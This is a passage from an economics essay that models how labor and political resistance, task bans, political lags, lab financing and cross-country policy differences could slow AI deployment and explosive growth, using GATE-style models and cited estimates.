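When resistance responds to the speed of deployment, most of the automation is delayed, but deployment later catches up. As deployment slows, the restrictions ease and k rises toward 0.25, above its fixed-friction value of 0.179. The two paths cross after about 21 years, when only 1.2 points of the gap remain. Summed over all years, the gap is still 20 percent larger with feedback. The late catch-up would matter mainly if the last few tasks were weak links that held back the rest of the economy.

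The third row represents workers who react to what AI could do rather than to what it has already done. Its strength is also set to give a 5.6-year lag when capability grows by 2 points a year. This version slows a fast takeoff the most. Even if AI could do every task and did none, companies would deploy it at only 5.5 points a year, compared with 9 under feedback from speed and 17.9 under the fixed friction. If capability grew by 10 points a year, the gap between capability and deployment would keep widening until AI could do everything.

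In the last row, laws stay as strict as they were in the first days after the jump, so k remains at 0.116 and deployment never catches up with the path under the fixed friction. A modeler could reproduce this row's path exactly by fixing k at 0.116. If nobody repeals the laws, the feedback adds only an explanation of how strict they are and a prediction that a larger jump would make them stricter.

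### Permanent bans

All these versions of resistance only postpone automation, whereas a ban that permanently reserves some tasks for people limits how far output can rise. The size of the limit depends on ρ, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another.

In *GATE*, the work of people and AI together forms a "labor composite". If AI does unlimited amounts of every unprotected task, those tasks drop out of the formula, since ρ is negative. If the displaced workers move into the protected tasks, which make up a share s of the total, each protected task gets 1/s times as much work as before. The composite then rises to

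(s × (1/s)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = s^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

times its starting level. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same expression for tasks that resist automation for technical reasons. The table uses GATE's default of ρ = −0.65.

| Protected share of tasks | Composite if workers move to protected tasks | Composite if workers stay in their old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 345 times | 35 times |
| 30% | 21 times | 6.4 times |
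| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |

Output would rise by less at first, because production also needs buildings and equipment. With GATE's default weight of 0.35 on capital and no new capital, a 345-fold increase in the composite raises output 45-fold. If capital eventually grows in proportion to output, output also rises 345-fold.

Even a ceiling that allows a 5.8-fold increase in output leaves room for almost seven years of growth at 30 percent a year. A law that reserved half of all tasks for people would therefore not rule out a period of explosive growth, but it would guarantee that the period ended. A union that protects a few occupations affects the final level of output much more than it affects whether growth accelerates.

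A ceiling that responds to job loss can lower the final level of the composite, which no value of k and no fixed delay can do. If legislators added occupations to the protected list as layoffs mounted, and the protected share rose from 10 to 30 percent, the ceiling would fall by 94 percent.

However, the numbers are very sensitive to ρ. GATE allows values from −5 to −0.2, and across that range, protecting a tenth of tasks limits the composite to between 16 and a million times its starting level.

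For a long time, bans would also matter less than the assumption of unlimited AI suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, less than 3 percent of the 3.6 billion human workers in GATE. They also point out that if AI added only nine times the existing human input on each task, full automation would raise output at most tenfold.

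In that second case, protecting a tenth of tasks would not reduce output. With nine digital workers for each human, output would be highest if every task got ten times its original labor. If all the humans worked in the protected tenth, they would supply exactly that much labor there, and AI could do the rest. In general, a ban starts to reduce output once there are more than (1 − s)/s digital workers per human, where s is the protected share of tasks. That threshold is nine when a tenth of tasks is protected, about 2.3 at 30 percent and one at 50 percent. This assumes that people can do any task equally well, which may not hold for displaced accountants hired as nurses, for example.

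The formula leaves out several other things. AI might invent tools that make people more productive at protected tasks, which would raise the ceiling. Customers might also find a way to do without a protected service. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, argues that consumers themselves are a limit, since even a rich person has only 24 hours a day to use what the economy produces. A law reserving a job for humans would also change little where customers already choose to pay people for it. The essay notes that people with high incomes keep paying baristas to pour coffee, though machines can already do it.

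According to FAI, growth will probably never be sustained at 30 percent, even without a ban, and AI will more likely produce a series of temporary accelerations as it spreads through the economy. If that is right, there is less of a takeoff for resistance to slow, and a fixed friction fitted to past data would be less misleading.

### Restrictions that arrive too late

The feedback in the examples so far acts immediately, but contracts and laws take time. If the same 50-point jump occurs with a five-year political lag, k depends on how fast companies were deploying AI five years earlier.

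For the first five years, the delayed feedback has no effect, and only the ordinary frictions in k0 slow companies down. Deployment starts at 12.5 points a year, and by the end of the fifth year the gap has shrunk from 50 points to 14, compared with 20 under the fixed friction and 26 under immediate feedback. Over this period, the fixed friction therefore slows automation more than the delayed feedback does.

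Then the restrictions arrive, set by the deployment rate of five years earlier, 12.5 points a year. The value of k drops from 0.25 to 0.071, and deployment falls from 3.6 points a year to 1. By this time the boom is mostly over. The gap reaches 5 points after about 12.5 years, slightly sooner than with the fixed friction. A long lag can therefore make resistance that responds to job loss, otherwise the stronger of the two, slow deployment less than a fixed friction does, while making both the boom and the halt more sudden.

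The median takeoff in Davidson's 2023 simulation lasts about three years, so resistance with a five-year lag would start after the takeoff had ended. Chueri and Törnberg say political economists usually assume that conflict begins only after workers have lost their jobs. If that is right, resistance that responds to job loss would hardly slow a takeoff that fast. Screenwriters and dockworkers acted before they had lost their jobs, which is a reason to give more weight, for organized occupations, to the version in which workers resist because they fear job loss.

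A late ban would also have to reverse automation that has already happened. Suppose a legislature reserves 30 percent of tasks for people when AI already does 80 percent. To comply fully, companies would have to remove AI from a tenth of all tasks. With unlimited AI and ρ = −0.65, the labor composite would fall from 59 times its original level to 21 times, a drop of 64 percent. The loss would be smaller with less AI, but few governments would knowingly cause even a fraction of it. They would more likely exempt AI systems already in use and forbid new ones, which would leave deployment at 80 percent.

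Companies would also fight the removal of AI harder than they would have fought an early limit on it. *The AI Layoff Trap* argues for early policy because investments in AI are largely irreversible and even the threat of automation can reshape a market before anyone loses a job. In a simulation, the same public pressure should therefore produce a weaker restriction the longer AI has been in use.

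A delay may also have lasting effects if it comes early enough. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* suggests phased rollouts in finance, health care administration and legal services to keep adoption below the point where new human tasks appear too slowly to preserve labor's share of income. In such a model, a few years of delay before that point could save jobs that the same delay afterward could not. Neither kind of friction has a built-in advantage here, though a fixed delay is already in place when AI arrives and resistance has to form first.

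### Job losses that weaken the opposition

During a long lag, layoffs may also weaken workers' ability to organize. The earlier estimate from studies of robots implied that pressure from unions peaks when about 23 percent of workers have lost their jobs. Under the same formula, doubling displacement from 5 to 10 percent increases new pressure by only about 60 percent. At 46 percent displacement, unions generate no more new pressure than at about 9 percent.

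In the example with the 50-point jump, φ would have to fall from 20 to about 4.5 for the fixed friction to become the stronger brake. If φ falls in proportion to organizing capacity, that capacity would have to fall by 78 percent, which happens in the formula when about 34 percent of the workforce has been displaced. Erosion of organizing capacity alone would therefore hardly change the comparison early in a takeoff. It could change the comparison if the political lag were also long, because displacement might pass 34 percent before unions had their first chance to bargain.

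The 34 percent figure is as uncertain as the estimate it is based on. A third of the workforce without jobs would still be a large voting bloc if they turned out to vote.

### Research that continues in the laboratories

Even resistance that greatly slows deployment may not slow the development of AI. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides, begins with a passage from *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He accepts that society or regulators could easily slow the use of AI in medicine or law, but argues that automating AI research is enough, because the automated researchers would solve the remaining problems themselves.

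To test this idea, Davidson and colleagues treat AI as the product of three things: software quality, the number of chips and the quality of each chip. AI takes over some fraction of the work in four activities, and each makes AI better or more plentiful. With their estimates, growth becomes explosive if

0.5 f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5 f_h > 1

Here f_Y is the automated fraction of the work that produces ordinary output, and f_S, f_h and f_A are the automated fractions of research on software, chips and technology in general. The weights reflect how quickly returns diminish in each kind of research. Chip research has by far the largest weight because chips improved so quickly in the past relative to the research effort.

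The condition can hold without any automation of ordinary work. If f_Y and f_A are zero, automating 17 percent of both software and chip research is enough, since 0.17 + 5 × 0.17 = 1.02. If workers and legislators kept AI out of half of all ordinary tasks, the sum would fall by 0.5. Automating another 10 percent of chip research would offset that.

So according to this model, the resistance that matters most for capability would have to come from chip engineers and software researchers. These groups have so far done little to keep AI out of their work. It is less clear whether software research could sustain an explosion by itself. The rounded condition gives it a weight of 1, which puts full automation exactly on the threshold. The underlying estimates range from 0.825, based on a chess program, which is too low to sustain an explosion, to about 1.3 for other software, which is high enough.

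There are good reasons not to read the condition as a forecast. It covers only whether growth eventually becomes explosive, which might be decades away. It also assumes that chip research will keep its past returns. Finally, the model behind it lets AI and human labor replace each other more easily within each activity than GATE does, so a few research tasks that only people can do would slow progress in the model less than they might in a real laboratory.

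*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI laboratories still depend on the rest of the economy. It measures AI with an index of capabilities and calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. A rough estimate based on engineers' reports puts the gain at about 9 percent per point since the arrival of coding agents. The paper stresses that this number is uncertain and has been rising. As long as it stays below the threshold, laboratories need more researchers or more computing power to keep progress from slowing, and somebody has to pay for them.

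*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* names computing power and training data as possible limits on software progress. Workplace restrictions could reduce the supply of both, because a company that cannot use AI on a task buys less AI and generates fewer records of how AI performs that task.

How much resistance slows AI progress depends heavily on the simulation. Potlogea and Ho explain that GATE cannot produce a software-only explosion unless the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000 percent a year. A modeler who added resistance to GATE would find that slower deployment also slows AI progress, partly because of this restriction. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, the same resistance might barely affect AI progress.

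### How lost revenue could slow AI

If restrictions cut AI companies' sales, the companies have less money for chips and research, but this effect is slow, as Anthropic's data center financing shows. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), outside investors have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion of debt for the project.

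About $34.5 billion of this pays for specialized Google chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays to build five data centers. Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of the chips, have promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stop.

Lenders in this arrangement rely on revenue that Anthropic has yet to earn. If a wave of restrictions reduced its sales next year, most of the chips in the current deal would probably still arrive, since the lenders expect to release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. The lower sales would hurt the next deal instead. A simulation that cut AI investment in the same month as revenue would therefore show the effect of resistance too early.

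Expectations could work faster, because lenders can react to a strike or an election before any sales disappear. Epoch AI notes that lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a change in regulation and would normally charge more for that risk. The largest part of the chip loan, $24 billion backed by Broadcom, pays 5.75 percent interest. A smaller part, which lacks that backing and is repaid last, pays 8.5 percent.

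If fear of a backlash raised the rate on the $24 billion to 8.5 percent, the additional interest would be $660 million a year. That is about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026, which had passed $47 billion, so the higher rate would hardly slow the company down. It would slow down if lenders refused to lend, which they might do if an AI company defaulted after new laws drove away its customers.

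How much restrictions would reduce capability depends on whether they only lower revenue or also slow its growth. In the earlier example, effective compute grows tenfold and capability rises by 20 points each year. If restrictions permanently halved the stock of chips and nothing else changed, capability would be 6 points lower at any given date, a delay of less than four months. If restrictions instead slowed hardware growth as much as the data-center refusals did in that example, going from no tasks to all of them would take 6.7 years instead of 5.

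Resistance that responds to job loss therefore slows capability growth more than a fixed friction does. A constant lag of 5.6 years delays revenue but eventually lets it grow as fast as before. When resistance responds to job loss, the lag lengthens as AI accelerates, so revenue grows more slowly just when laboratories want to increase their spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* helps show the limit of this effect. In its models, the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If resistance halves the response of revenue to better AI, it halves the strength of the loop that runs through sales and chips, but it does not weaken the loop inside the laboratory. Once the laboratory loop can sustain itself, lost sales no longer prevent acceleration.

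### Whether one permissive country is enough

Resistance may also fail because it would have to succeed in nearly every country and keep succeeding. World output could in principle grow explosively even if only one country allowed full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu find no compelling evidence that governments could have done more than delay the effects of earlier breakthroughs such as the steam engine.

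One country would need time to have this effect, however. If the permissive country produced 1 percent of world output and grew by 50 percent a year while every other country grew by 3 percent, world growth would reach 30 percent only after about 13 years. By then, the permissive country would produce 57 percent of world output. If it started with a quarter of world output, this would take less than four years. The policy of the United States or China therefore matters far more for the timing of takeoff than that of a small state.

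The small country would also have trouble growing that fast. It would need chips, electricity and materials that other countries produce, and customers for what it made. Other governments could cut off any of these.

The permissive country's gains may not reach people elsewhere. In the example, output in the other countries would be only 47 percent higher after 13 years, even though world growth had become explosive. Foreigners would benefit if they could buy cheap goods from the permissive country or owned shares in its companies, but its government would have little reason to tax those companies for the benefit of workers abroad. A forecast of world output can therefore be correct even if almost nobody experiences the growth it predicts. Whether resistance "failed" depends on whether the forecaster is interested in world growth or in growth where the resisters live.

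Restrictive countries can also use trade policy to protect their rules. *The AI Layoff Trap* warns that a tax on automation in a single country could push the use of AI offshore. It suggests international coordination or a border adjustment, a charge on imports that matches a domestic tax, as some governments do with carbon. Suppose a human accountant charges 100 for a report, and AI can write it for 40. A domestic tax of 70 would raise the price of the AI report to 110, so customers would stay with the accountant. But without a border charge, they could order the report from abroad for 40. A charge of 70 on the import would raise that price to 110 as well.

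Such a charge would be hard to collect, because customs officers cannot see whether a person or an AI wrote a report that arrives by email. It would also not help accountants keep foreign customers. England could not stop its textile machines from reaching other countries, and software is easier to move. Offshore competition is much less of a threat to workers whose task has to happen in a particular place. For example, a foreign country's permissive laws do not allow driverless taxis to operate in New York.

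If a country falls behind, fear of its rivals' armies may lead its government to relax its rules even when trade does not, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of threatened rulers suggests. This pressure would grow with the permissive country's lead, so a simulation could make k in each country rise with its distance from the most automated rival. That would offset some of the feedback from job loss.

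Governments also imitate each other, which weakens the claim that at least one exception is nearly certain. If 50 countries decided independently and each had a 90 percent chance of restricting AI, the chance that all of them would do so is about 0.5 percent. If they copied each other so closely that they acted as five independent blocs, each with the same 90 percent chance, that figure would rise to 59 percent.

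Governments can copy permissive rules as well as restrictive ones. California lifted its prohibition on driverless trucks after dozens of other jurisdictions had authorized testing. In the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, legislators who discussed AI and work proposed enabling AI more than twice as often as restricting it. If governments copied the most common position today, they would probably speed up deployment. A large employment shock in one influential country could lead it to restrict AI, and others might quickly follow. A simulation that modeled each country's politics independently would miss how quickly restrictions could spread.
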